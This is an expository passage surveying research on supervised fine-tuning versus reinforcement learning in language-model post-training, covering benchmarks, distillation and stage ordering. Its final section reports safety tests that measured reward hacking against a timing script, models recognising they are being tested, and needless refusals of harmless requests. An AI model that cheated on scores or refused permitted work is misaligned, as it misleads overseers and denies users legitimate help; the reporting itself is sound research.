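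A program checked every step, which showed that the model had learned valid shortcuts that combine several rules into one step. Rejection sampling improved faster at first, then stalled. It also taught the model many invalid shortcuts from answers that happened to end correctly, while GRPO discouraged steps that were more common in wrong answers. Because of the token limit, the base model's score of zero understates its ability. It had already learned all the rules and mainly lacked the space to apply them, so the ability it gained was taking several steps at once.

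The same effect appeared in Qwen3-4B when it was trained to simplify logic circuits. After SFT on single steps, the model rarely solved circuits that were too long for the token limit, even in 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 circuits at four increasing levels of difficulty, with 16 attempts each. It also correctly used a shortcut that training had never demonstrated or required on 7 of the 9 circuits used to test this.

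RL can teach a model to solve problems that the base model almost never solves, because each round of training samples from the current model. Suppose a solution needs four steps, and the base model gets each one right 10% of the time, so it produces the full solution about once in 10,000 attempts. If RL on easier problems raises the success rate on each step to 70%, the model produces the full solution in 24% of attempts, and RL can start to reinforce it directly.

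Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied this process in chess. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, used SFT to teach them to write out possible continuations, and ran GRPO on puzzles. RL steadily raised pass@1, while pass@16 stayed nearly flat in all but the smallest model tested. On easy puzzles, RL mostly made correct moves the model already preferred more likely. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three, but it also made wrong moves more likely. These opposite effects help explain why pass@16 barely changed.

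The chess result is weaker evidence of a new ability, because a move with a probability "below 5%" can still turn up in repeated attempts. At 4%, it appears at least once in 16 attempts about half the time. The study does show how much RL depends on pretraining. With the largest amount of RL, the models' ranking by pretraining loss almost exactly matched their ranking by puzzle accuracy, with a correlation of 0.99.

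### Combining skills and inventing them

In these experiments, RL combined or selected things the model could already do. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested combination directly. The researchers taught a model functions that transform strings of letters, gave the functions meaningless names, and then used RL on problems that apply one function to the result of another. The model learned combinations it had not seen, including some of more than two functions. RL on single functions did not have this effect, and neither did next-token training on the same data. According to a summary of the study under the same title, the base model caught up with the RL-trained model at large $k$ on problems with one function and largely did so with two, but not with three or more.

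Abdulsalam and colleagues object that Yuan and colleagues started from a large pretrained model, which may already have known how to combine functions in general. *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?* (2025) supports this objection. A model pretrained only on single operations scored 0% on tasks that combined two, and GRPO didn't help. GRPO improved performance when the pretraining data also included a modest share of combined tasks.

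Something similar may happen in agents. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) found that an RL-trained agent's lead over its base model grew with the number of attempts, whereas in mathematics the lead usually shrinks. The paper attributes this to RL favoring the base model's existing strategies that make better use of retrieved information. An RL-trained agent can therefore solve tasks that its base model could not, even when the base model was already capable of each part of the solution.

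There is much less evidence that RL can create an entirely new method. In *Select and Improve* (2026), Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman used SFT to teach Qwen2.5-1.5B to solve arithmetic puzzles. One copy learned to work forward from the start, another learned to work backward from the result, and a third was trained on both methods. All three solved about 80% of short puzzles. After RL on longer puzzles, the first two leveled off at about 60% and 50%, while the third exceeded 95% because it had learned which method suited which puzzle. The researchers saw no new methods appear. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports that RL raised accuracy on unseen combinations of programming skills from near zero to between 60% and 70%, but left it near zero on problems that needed a qualitatively different solution. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that RL also failed on mathematics problems that needed new strategies,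 and had only limited success on problems that required combining skills.

Outside help can make RL more likely to add new abilities. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gave a model a little guidance from a teacher on problems it had never solved. Some of its rollouts then succeeded, which gave RL something to reinforce, and pass@256 rose more consistently than with ordinary RL. But *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that when pretraining leaves basic retrieval and reasoning skills weak, supervised fine-tuning of the whole model doesn't add them unless it lasts about as long as pretraining did.

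## When has supervised fine-tuning matched or beaten reinforcement learning?

SFT can train a model on solutions it would almost never find by sampling, so it has an advantage whenever good solutions are already available. Since 2023, researchers have reported that several SFT models, some trained on about a thousand examples, match or beat models trained with RL. Many of those examples came from stronger models that had been trained with RL, so it is hard to credit the results to SFT alone.

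### LIMA and what preference tests missed

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA without RL on 1,000 prompts and answers, mostly taken from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow. Crowd workers compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other assistants on 300 prompts. They rated LIMA's answer as equal to or better than the other model's in 65% of comparisons with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, and in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4. DaVinci003 came from a different base model, so the result doesn't show what RLHF would have added to LLaMA.

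When the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on up to 16 times as many forum answers, ChatGPT's ratings of its helpfulness stayed flat, but filtering the answers for quality raised the ratings by half a point on a six-point scale. Adding just 30 example dialogues to LIMA's training data raised the share of excellent replies in conversation from 45% to 76%. The researchers proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which style and format to use.

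In preference tests of this kind, raters reward style and can miss errors. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) examined models fine-tuned on ChatGPT's answers. Crowd workers rated these models highly because their answers were fluent, confident and well structured, but the models did no better than their base models on standard benchmarks. Broad imitation of ChatGPT did not improve accuracy on factual questions and sometimes lowered it. LIMA was trained to imitate people rather than ChatGPT, but its main test had the same weakness.

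A thousand examples can also teach more than style. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) trained Llama 3 8B either on LIMA's examples or on 1,000 examples of a particular task. The task examples worked far better on grade-school mathematics and questions that require several steps of reasoning.

### Imitating DeepSeek-R1

The best-known comparison of SFT and RL on the same base model is in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model R1. DeepSeek trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B by SFT on 800,000 examples generated with R1. It trained another with RL on mathematics, programming and science problems for more than 10,000 steps, or over 5 million rollouts. The table shows the results in percent.

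| Training of Qwen2.5-32B | AIME 2024 | AIME 2024, most common of 64 answers | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on R1's outputs | 72.6 | 83.3 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| RL | 47.0 | 60.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |

The distilled model scored higher on the AIME with one attempt per problem than the RL model did with a majority vote over 64 attempts. But the distilled model's teacher, R1, has about 20 times as many parameters and had been through extensive RL. The experiment therefore compares RL on a small model with RL on a much larger model that the small one then learns to imitate. The comparison with GRPO in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* has the same structure.

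DeepSeek's comparison also leaves out the cost of training the teacher, R1. R1's training after pretraining took 147,000 GPU hours, or about $294,000 at DeepSeek's assumed price of $2 per GPU hour. That would be expensive for a single student, but developers can reuse a teacher. DeepSeek trained six students, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on the same examples.

The report also describes R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1 that DeepSeek trained by running RL directly on its large base model, with no demonstrations to learn from. R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, higher than that of any of the distilled students. DeepSeek concludes that distillation is economical and effective, but that advancing "beyond the boundaries of human intelligence" may still require stronger base models and larger-scale RL.

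### Reasoning from about a thousand examples

Two studies from early 2025 tested how little data SFT needs to produce a reasoning model. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, collected about 59,000 questions, used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking to generate reasoning and an answer for each, and selected 1,000 for quality, difficulty and variety. Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, used 817 mathematics problems with solutions from people, DeepSeek-R1 and other models. Both teams ran SFT on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and compared their models with o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model trained with large-scale RL.

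| Model | Reasoning examples | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, s1 tests | 0 | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| s1 | 1,000 | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, LIMO tests | 0 | 16.5 | 79.4 | 48.0 |
| LIMO | 817 | 57.1 | 94.8 | 66.7 |
| o1-preview | Unknown | 44.6 | 85.5 | 73.3 |

Both SFT models beat o1-preview at mathematics but not at science. The s1 model also scored slightly higher than the Qwen model that DeepSeek trained with over 5 million rollouts. However, its lead on the AIME was one problem, and s1 started from the instruction-tuned version of Qwen. Training s1 took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs.

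The two teams' AIME scores for the same model before fine-tuning differ by 10 points. Muennighoff and colleagues took the model's most probable answer to each problem, while Ye and colleagues averaged 16 random samples. LIMO's 7-point lead over s1 is therefore little evidence that LIMO is better.

Muennighoff and colleagues also improved the model's results after training with a technique called budget forcing. When the model generates the marker that ends its reasoning, a program replaces the marker with the word "Wait", so the model continues and often checks its answer. With budget forcing, s1 reached 56.7% on the AIME, close to its teacher's 60.0%.

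These small datasets took a lot of work to build. In one test, training on the 1,000 selected examples gave 50.0% on the AIME, compared with 36.7% for a random 1,000 from the same pool and 53.3% for all 59,000. Selection thus saved nearly all the training time, but the researchers had to generate the whole pool first. Ye and colleagues started from tens of millions of problems and used several reasoning models, including R1, to find the difficult ones. Both teams also started from a model that Alibaba had already trained extensively after pretraining.

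Ye and colleagues present LIMO as evidence against the claim that SFT memorizes. The training set contained no Chinese, yet accuracy on problems from a Chinese high-school competition rose from 27.3% to 75.4%. Across ten benchmarks, most of them in mathematics, average accuracy rose from 49.9% to 72.8%. SFT on 100,000 shorter solutions from the NuminaMath dataset instead lowered the average from 49.9% to 32.3%. Both models were trained with the same loss function, so the difference must come from the data. Ye and colleagues didn't test programming, conversation or instruction following, so their results can't rule out the drops in performance that Huan and colleagues found in some of those areas.

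### A million examples, and fairer tests

Smaller models seem to need far more data. For *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 experiments on how to choose questions, teachers and answers, and used the results to build OpenThoughts3, a public dataset of 1.2 million examples. The teacher was QwQ-32B, a reasoning model that Alibaba had trained with RL. SFT on this dataset produced OpenThinker3-7B, which averaged 55.3% over 12 benchmarks in mathematics, programming and science, compared with 52.9% for AceReason-Nemotron-7B, which NVIDIA had trained with RL.

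Three benchmarks account for most of OpenThinker3's lead, and AceReason did slightly better on the 2024 AIME, with 71.0% against 69.0%. NVIDIA trained AceReason from DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter distilled model, which averaged 42.9%, so RL on about 57,000 problems added 10 points. OpenThinker3 started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and learned from more examples and a different teacher. A good SFT dataset can therefore produce a better small model than RL on top of an older SFT dataset, but this comparison doesn't show which method would have added more to the same model.

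OpenThinker3's abilities did not carry over to tasks that require using software tools. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) reports that the model averaged 0.6 on a set of agent benchmarks, where the best 32B models score above 30. DeepSeek's distilled 7B model scored 0.5, so this weakness is not specific to OpenThinker3's training data.

Lu and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison in experiments on images, starting every method from the same model and the same pool of examples. The training labels for recognizing and locating objects came from existing datasets, not from a teacher model. On four out-of-distribution tests, Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 57.6% after ordinary SFT, 59.5% after GRPO and 61.1% after SFT without the hard examples. (The paper prints 62.1 for the last figure, but the four scores average 61.1.) SFT without the hard examples was 3.2 to 4.9 times as fast as GRPO, including the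 time spent finding those examples.

This advantage depended on how many parameters the researchers trained. In most runs, they trained only a small set of added parameters. When they trained all the parameters and tested recognition of art and drawings, SFT on medium examples tied with GRPO in the 7-billion-parameter model. In the 3-billion-parameter model, SFT scored 45.0% and GRPO scored 50.6%.

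Lu and colleagues also compared SFT with GRPO, an RL method, on 6,400 school problems with pictures. Over six reasoning benchmarks, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 53.1% after GRPO and 53.2% after SFT on its own correct answers. SFT on solutions from GLM-4.5, a much larger model, did only slightly better, at 53.9%, until the researchers kept only the solutions to medium-difficulty problems, which raised the average to 55.3%. Each method ran for only 400 steps, which may have been too few for RL.

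### RL after distillation

By early 2025, the reports on DeepSeek-R1 and NVIDIA's Llama-Nemotron models had concluded that distillation works better than RL for small and medium-sized models. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) showed in *AceReason-Nemotron* that developers can gain from using both. They used GRPO to train DeepSeek's distilled models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on about 49,000 mathematics problems. The table compares the models' accuracy, in percent, with that of a 14-billion-parameter model that other NVIDIA researchers had trained by SFT on mathematics alone.

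| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled, 7B | 55.5 | 39.0 | 37.6 |
| The same model after RL on mathematics | 69.0 | 53.6 | 44.4 |
| Distilled, 14B | 69.7 | 50.2 | 53.1 |
| The same model after RL on mathematics | 78.6 | 67.4 | 58.9 |
| OpenMath-Nemotron-14B, SFT on mathematics | 76.3 | 63.0 | 19.3 |

RL on mathematics also improved programming, while OpenMath-Nemotron, the SFT model, was poor at it. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that RL transfers better across subjects. The scores before and after RL support the claim that training on mathematics improved programming. The comparison with OpenMath-Nemotron is weaker evidence, because DeepSeek's distilled models had already learned from R1's programming solutions and OpenMath-Nemotron had not. Without OpenMath-Nemotron's programming score before SFT, we can't tell whether it lost the ability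 or never had it.

The RL run also relied on a stronger model, though less directly than distillation does. Chen and colleagues had R1 attempt each problem up to eight times and kept only the problems where its most common answer was correct. They also used the length of R1's answers to remove easy problems.

With more SFT data, the two methods' results were closer. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) reports that RL raised a stronger 7-billion-parameter SFT model from 62.0% to 72.6% on the 2024 AIME, and from 48.4% to 64.8% on the 2025 AIME. OpenMath-Nemotron-7B, trained only with SFT, scored higher than the RL model on the 2024 exam, at 74.8%, but lower on the 2025 exam, at 61.2%. NVIDIA also compared RL with a heavily fine-tuned SFT model in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), and after relatively short training, RL matched or exceeded the SFT model in every domain tested.

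Developers of the strongest models often have no better model to imitate. Their demonstrations have to come from people or from their own models' filtered answers, as in rejection sampling. R1-Zero shows that RL can work without demonstrations when a program can check the answers. RL does less for abilities that the reward doesn't measure. R1-Zero scored 46.6% on IFEval, which tests instruction following, compared with 58.6% for its base model. DeepSeek considers SFT essential for tasks such as creative writing, where a reliable reward is hard to define.

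### Four checks on the comparisons

The table compares the main results on the same four questions. For AceReason-Nemotron, the teacher is R1, which generated the examples used to fine-tune the starting model.

| Result | Teacher trained with RL? | Teacher's cost counted? | Same base model and prompts? | Tested outside the training domain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIMA against DaVinci003 | No, people wrote the answers | No | Neither | On a few unusual prompts |
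| R1-distilled Qwen against RL | Yes | Reported separately | Same base model, different prompts | No |
| s1 against o1-preview | Not stated | No | Neither | No |
| LIMO against o1-preview | In part | No | Neither | Yes, on science and Chinese exams |
| OpenThinker3 against AceReason-Nemotron | Yes | No | Neither | Later, on agent tasks |
| Filtered SFT against GRPO, object tasks | No teacher model | Yes, for finding hard examples | Both | Yes |
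| Filtered SFT against GRPO, school problems | Yes | No | Both | Yes |
| AceReason-Nemotron before and after RL | Yes | No | Same model before and after | Yes, on programming |

Only the experiments on object tasks compare SFT and RL on equal terms without an RL-trained teacher, and the answers in those tasks are a single word or the position of a box. For long reasoning, SFT's clearest wins all involve a student that learned from a stronger model. A developer with access to such a model therefore has good reason to prefer SFT, or on-policy distillation, which has needed even less computation in some tests. But neither these wins nor the experiments that matched the number of rollouts show that SFT could have produced the teacher.

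### Does a small dataset teach reasoning or elicit it?

There are two competing explanations for the success of s1 and LIMO. One is elicitation, in which the model learned to reason during pretraining and the examples only prompt it to use that ability. The other is that SFT teaches the model something new. Muennighoff and colleagues favor elicitation because pretraining on trillions of tokens already exposes a model to large amounts of reasoning. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) repeats this view, calling the ability "latent in pretrained weights". Ye and colleagues go further and treat RL as a resource-intensive search for the same kind of reasoning that a well-chosen example could show directly. If they are right, an SFT model that matches an RL model has brought out the same ability with fewer resources.

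Their best evidence comes from training an older model, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, on the LIMO examples. It scored only 10.0% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 57.1% for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct after the same training. The two models have the same size and architecture, but Alibaba pretrained the newer one on much better mathematics and programming data. The LIMO examples can't replace that knowledge. This doesn't prove that the newer model could already reason at length, though, because a model with more background knowledge could also learn more from the same examples.

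Pretraining data may also have contained long chains of thought copied from other reasoning models. To rule this out, DeepSeek ran RL on Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba released before the first public reasoning models. The RL-trained model scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version. This suggests that RL can bring out or build long chains of reasoning without copied examples in pretraining, but nobody has run the same test with a small SFT dataset.

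Results from larger datasets are harder to explain as elicitation, because a few thousand examples should be enough to bring out an ability the model already has. Successive versions of the 7-billion-parameter OpenThinker model rose from 29.3% on the 2024 AIME with 114,000 examples to 60.7% with a million and 69.0% with 1.2 million. The quality of the data also improved between versions, so quantity doesn't explain the whole rise. When Ye and colleagues trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen on the same 114,000 examples, it scored 50.2%, which suggests that a weaker base model has more left to learn. Yue and colleagues found that distillation raised pass@k at every number of attempts, which also suggests that the examples teach the model something new.

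*What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) makes a similar distinction, accepting that much of what chat training changes is style but arguing that reasoning may not be so superficial. The two readings are compatible. A thousand examples can't contain all the mathematics that the AIME requires, so the model must have learned most of it earlier. But the examples can teach it to check intermediate results and to try another approach after a failure, which is useful if the model seldom did these things before.

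### Examples with wrong answers

If the examples mainly convey such habits, mistakes in them should do limited harm. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) cites a paper with this idea in its subtitle, "Structure, not content, is what matters!" In s1's training set, a grading model judged only 53.6% of the answers correct. Muennighoff and colleagues kept the wrong ones to capture the process of reasoning, and their model still gained 23 points on the AIME. Guha and colleagues tried many ways of filtering out bad answers, and none improved results significantly. A survey by Yu and colleagues cites evidence that chains of thought paraphrased by a language model can work better than manually constructed ones, even when the paraphrases contain errors.

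The structure of the reasoning did matter in LIMO. Ye and colleagues sorted solutions to the same 500 problems into five levels by how well they were organized, explained and checked. The model trained on the best solutions scored about 15 points higher on the AIME than the one trained on the worst.

These results don't show that errors are generally harmless. A long solution with a wrong final answer may still contain mostly correct steps, and s1 was never compared with an otherwise identical model trained only on correct answers. Setlur and colleagues found that inserting bad steps into correct solutions made their smaller models worse. Factual errors are also unlikely to be harmless, because a model that learns a wrong date from a demonstration has no later step in which to correct it.

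## Why do developers usually run supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning?

RL reinforces what a model already does some of the time, so it has no successes to reinforce on a task the model never gets right. SFT can raise the success rate above zero. Even flawed demonstrations can teach the model useful habits, such as checking its work, and these may be nearly enough for RL to start working. Too much SFT, however, can reduce how much the model gains from RL.

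### When every rollout fails

In GRPO, a group of eight rollouts provides no learning signal if all eight fail or all eight succeed, because every advantage is then zero. The table shows how often each case occurs.

| Chance of success per attempt | All eight wrong | All eight right | Some of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.2% | 0% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 92.3% | 0% | 7.7% |
| 10% | 43.0% | 0% | 57.0% |
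| 50% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 99.2% |
| 90% | 0% | 43.0% | 57.0% |
| 99% | 0% | 92.3% | 7.7% |

GRPO therefore gets the most signal from problems that the model solves about half the time. In August 2026, Microsoft's *When Does RL Actually Help Fine-Tuning?* compared training at controlled difficulty levels on a structured-output task, using the public ABO dataset. It concluded that room for improvement is not enough by itself to make RL worthwhile after SFT. The table suggests one reason, since a task that the model always fails has the most room for improvement but gives GRPO no signal.

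Which problems are useful also changes during training. *Audio-R1* (2026), which trained a model on questions about audio, notes that a nearly solved task still uses up rollouts but teaches the model little. Developers can drop such problems, but a few rollouts don't measure difficulty reliably. A model that solves a problem 10% of the time will still fail eight attempts in a row 43% of the time. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) reexamined problems that had seemed unlearnable and found that models improved on them, though at about a third of the usual rate.

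A model may also fail because it doesn't know how to present an answer. In *ACLArena* (2026), RL without prior SFT on search tasks reduced the share of answers in a valid format and increased the share that ran out of space. The same problem ruined the card-game runs in which Chu and colleagues skipped SFT. A little SFT can fix it. When Jin and colleagues repeated the card-game experiment, the model had learned the format by checkpoint 50 of an SFT run with more than 1,000. (A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training.)

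### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

RL can work on a strong base model without SFT first. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero this way, starting from a base model that already solved some AIME problems, so there were correct answers to reinforce. However, R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. The reward depended on the final answer and a basic format, so making the reasoning readable did not increase it. DeepSeek therefore began R1's training with SFT on a few thousand readable chains of thought, then ran RL.

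For R1, SFT mainly improved the style of the reasoning. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) describes R1-Zero as a way to seed reasoning behavior for the full R1 run, so some of what SFT taught R1 came from earlier RL.

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) tested how early RL can work. They pretrained a model and applied SFT, RL, or SFT followed by RL to intermediate checkpoints. RL alone improved the model after only about 4 billion tokens of pretraining, and it often matched SFT followed by RL. According to *Primitives and Paths* (2026), SFT followed by RL tended to narrow the model's range of answers in these experiments, while RL alone could raise both pass@1 and pass@k at higher k.

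Jin and colleagues had less success when they skipped SFT. After 400 steps of GRPO, Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 7.7% to 12.3% on the 2025 AIME but fell from 33.9% to 15.2% on GPQA, a science test. Guessing should give about 25%, so the model was probably failing to state its answers properly.

RL without SFT may still depend on imitation, because a recent base model may already have learned from many worked solutions during midtraining, the stage before SFT. Lambert notes that midtraining has become almost indistinguishable from SFT in some ways, and that both seed reasoning behavior. Larger models also tend to need less SFT data, or to gain nothing from much of it.

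### How much SFT is best?

Jin and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on the card game with SFT, then started RL from many checkpoints of that run. They tested the model with the changed values for face cards. During SFT, accuracy under the new values peaked at checkpoint 140 and then declined, while accuracy under the old values kept rising. RL with PPO restored some of the lost accuracy, but only when it started between checkpoints 420 and 1,200, and accuracy generally did not exceed the early peak.

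They repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B and GRPO. The table shows the percentage of hands solved for some of the 16 checkpoints.

| SFT checkpoint | Old values, before RL | New values, before RL | New values, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20.1 | 19.7 | 16.7 |
| 400 | 32.5 | 15.4 | 16.7 |
| 800 | 46.6 | 14.1 | 19.7 |
| 1,100 | 57.3 | 13.7 | 16.2 |
| 1,200 | 61.1 | 17.5 | 12.0 |
| 1,500 | 61.1 | 14.1 | 7.7 |

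The test had 234 hands, so a 3-point gap is just seven hands. The pattern across checkpoints is more convincing. RL improved accuracy under the new values when it started from any of the eight checkpoints between 400 and 1,100, and reduced it when it started from any other.

The researchers attribute these limits to the balance of rewards. In the range where RL helped, the Llama model solved roughly 40% to 80% of ordinary hands before RL, so its training included plenty of both right and wrong answers. The Qwen results fit this explanation poorly, because RL helped when the model solved only 32% of ordinary hands and did harm when it solved 61%. The researchers also suggest that long SFT makes a model's answers too uniform for RL to explore alternatives, which could explain the upper limit.

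It would also be hard to stop SFT at the peak. The loss on ordinary hands kept falling after the peak, so it couldn't be used to tell when to stop. The researchers could find the best checkpoint by testing with the new rule, but a developer doesn't usually know in advance which changes a model will face. The peak also looks somewhat better than it is because it was chosen as the highest of many noisy scores.

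In a broader test, the researchers ran SFT on public mathematics solutions, followed by RL with DAPO. Qwen2.5-7B's average on six benchmarks outside mathematics fell from 55.3% to 51.1% after SFT, then recovered to 54.6% after RL. Its mathematics average rose from 36.5% to 37.8% after SFT and to 43.2% after RL. RL again reversed most of the loss outside mathematics, but there was no early peak, because that average was highest before SFT.

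### Why the best SFT score can mislead

SFT and RL teams often work separately, and the SFT team usually hands over the model that scores highest. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, tested this practice on hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters, using over a million GPU hours. For Llama 3 8B, average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks after SFT accounted for only 43% of the variation in average accuracy after RL.

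Repeated examples caused some of the mismatch. Mistral-NeMo-12B's SFT score rose through four passes over the same data, but its score after RL stopped improving beyond two. In one comparison on the MATH-500 benchmark, Llama trained on varied, unrepeated examples scored 5 points lower after SFT than Llama trained on repeated ones, but 5.9 points higher after RL. Some repetition still helped, since two passes over half the examples usually beat one pass over all of them, both before and after RL. The eight passes that worked best in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* may therefore be too many for a model that will go on to RL.

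The SFT score was also misleading when the model was trained on the shortest solutions. It rose quickly, probably because those solutions resembled what the model already wrote, but the score after RL was lower than with a random selection.

More SFT greatly improved Qwen3-4B's score before RL, but it left the score after RL unchanged in one experiment and lowered it in another. This is consistent with evidence cited in the survey by Yu and colleagues that SFT helps later RL mainly when the base model is weak and can do harm when the base model is strong.

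Kang and colleagues then looked for better ways to choose a model for RL. The table shows how closely each measure's ranking of the SFT models matched their ranking after RL, where 1 is a perfect match. The first two columns compare different amounts of training on the same kind of data, and the last two compare different selections of examples.

| Measure after SFT | Llama, amount | Mistral, amount | Llama, selection | Mistral, selection |
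|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Pass@64 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Loss on held-out examples | 0.94 | 0.90 | – | – |

Pass@64 counts a problem as solved even if the model solves it only occasionally, and RL can make those successes reliable. A rising loss on held-out examples is a sign that the model has fitted its training examples too closely. The ordinary SFT score is a fair guide to performance after RL, with correlations of about 0.7 or more, but it is least reliable when developers raise it by repeating training examples or using easy ones.

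### Choosing between SFT and RL for each problem

Developers who run SFT first have to decide in advance when to stop. Hybrid Post-Training, which Lv and colleagues proposed alongside their unified gradient formula, makes the choice separately for each problem during training. The model writes eight answers, and a program calculates the share that are right, $P$. The loss for that problem is then

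$$L = \begin{cases} L_{\text{RL}} & \text{if } P > \gamma \\ L_{\text{SFT}} & \text{if } P \le \gamma \end{cases}$$

For the Qwen models, the threshold $\gamma$ was 0, so training used a demonstration only when all eight answers were wrong, a case that gives GRPO no learning signal. For Llama 3.1 8B, $\gamma$ was 2/8, so the model also learned from the demonstration when one or two answers were right.

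The researchers tested the method on six mathematics benchmarks, including the AIME, MATH-500 and a set of olympiad problems. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.3 | 15.6 | 4.6 |
| SFT | 44.5 | 36.9 | 5.9 |
| GRPO | 43.1 | 34.0 | 9.6 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 46.5 | – | – |
| Hybrid Post-Training | 52.7 | 41.9 | 18.2 |

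On MATH-500, the 7-billion-parameter hybrid model solved 58 problems that the GRPO model missed, and missed 15 that the GRPO model solved. It also had the highest pass@1024 of the methods compared, so its higher single-attempt accuracy did not come from narrowing the range of problems it could solve.

### Stage-by-stage results after fixing the software

In that table, SFT on worked solutions raised Llama's score by only 1.3 points, which looks suspicious. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, found a likely cause in widely used training software. When a batch of examples is too large for memory, the software splits it into parts and adds up their gradients. In one common configuration, a bug kept only the first part's gradient. A second, less serious bug gave each part the same weight, however many tokens it contained.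 Fixing both raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score after SFT on six benchmarks from 48.3% to 54.0%.

The researchers then ran SFT and then GRPO, the usual order, on a public set of about 46,000 mathematics problems with solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. Several mixed methods, including Hybrid Post-Training, had used the same set. The table shows average accuracy in percent. The Llama averages cover five mathematics benchmarks instead of six.

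| Training | Qwen, mathematics | Qwen, science and general knowledge | Llama, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 52.2 | 52.4 | 33.9 |
| SFT, then 50 steps of RL | 55.6 | 59.2 | – |
| SFT, then 500 steps of RL | 57.0 | 59.9 | 43.7 |
| Hybrid Post-Training, as published | 52.7 | 59.0 | 21.5 |

With the bugs fixed, SFT alone nearly matched Hybrid Post-Training in mathematics on Qwen and easily beat it on Llama. Running RL after SFT added another 4.8 points on Qwen and 9.8 on Llama. Most of Qwen's gain came in the first 50 steps, which used a higher learning rate than the 500-step run.

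The case for running SFT first is clearest with Llama. After SFT, it started RL at about 60% of the possible reward, while two mixed methods started near zero and never passed 30% in 500 steps. Qwen started RL above 80% and still improved, so the upper limit that Jin and colleagues found in the card game doesn't apply everywhere.

Part of RL's gain may come from shorter answers. Qwen's answers averaged about 5,000 tokens after SFT and 3,700 after RL. The tests cut answers off at 8,192 tokens, so some of the answers that RL appeared to correct may have been unfinished before. On GPQA-Diamond, Qwen's score rose from 24.6% after SFT, about what guessing would give, to 40.6% after RL.

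Limozin and colleagues compared their results with the published scores for Hybrid Post-Training rather than running it themselves. Its paper doesn't describe the SFT setup in detail, so they could only assume that the same bugs affected its SFT results. They also didn't test whether a mixed method would help after a proper SFT stage, and they trained just two models, only on mathematics.

The bugs may have affected other comparisons of SFT and RL too. Kang and colleagues ran SFT with LLaMA-Factory, one of the affected programs. The more serious bug occurs only when the program moves part of the training calculation to the computer's main memory to save GPU memory, so it may not have affected their results. The weighting bug is harder to avoid because it occurs whenever the parts of a batch contain different numbers of answer tokens.

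## Which stage sets a model's values and safety behaviour?

The comparisons so far mostly measured whether models solve mathematics and programming problems. Developers also want to control a model's conduct, such as whether it helps with a crime, cheats on a task or takes sides on a political question. The few studies that measured conduct after separate stages of training found that SFT set most of it and that later stages usually changed it less. RL may still be able to change conduct, and some of what a model learns through SFT comes from another model that learned it through RL.

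### Models given only the SFT stage

Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties*, a June 2026 update from the company's interpretability team, tested how Gemini behaves without the later stages. The researchers took the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, gave them only SFT on Gemini's own mixture of data, and compared them with the released models. The tests included several kinds of conduct:

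- In alignment dilemmas, a judging model decided whether Gemini made the wrong choice and whether it recognized that it was in a test.
- In refusal tests, the researchers measured unsafe answers to harmful requests and needless refusals of harmless requests that looked harmful.
- In a test of reward hacking, which means getting a high score by cheating, Gemini had to improve a program's speed against a timing script that it could not edit.
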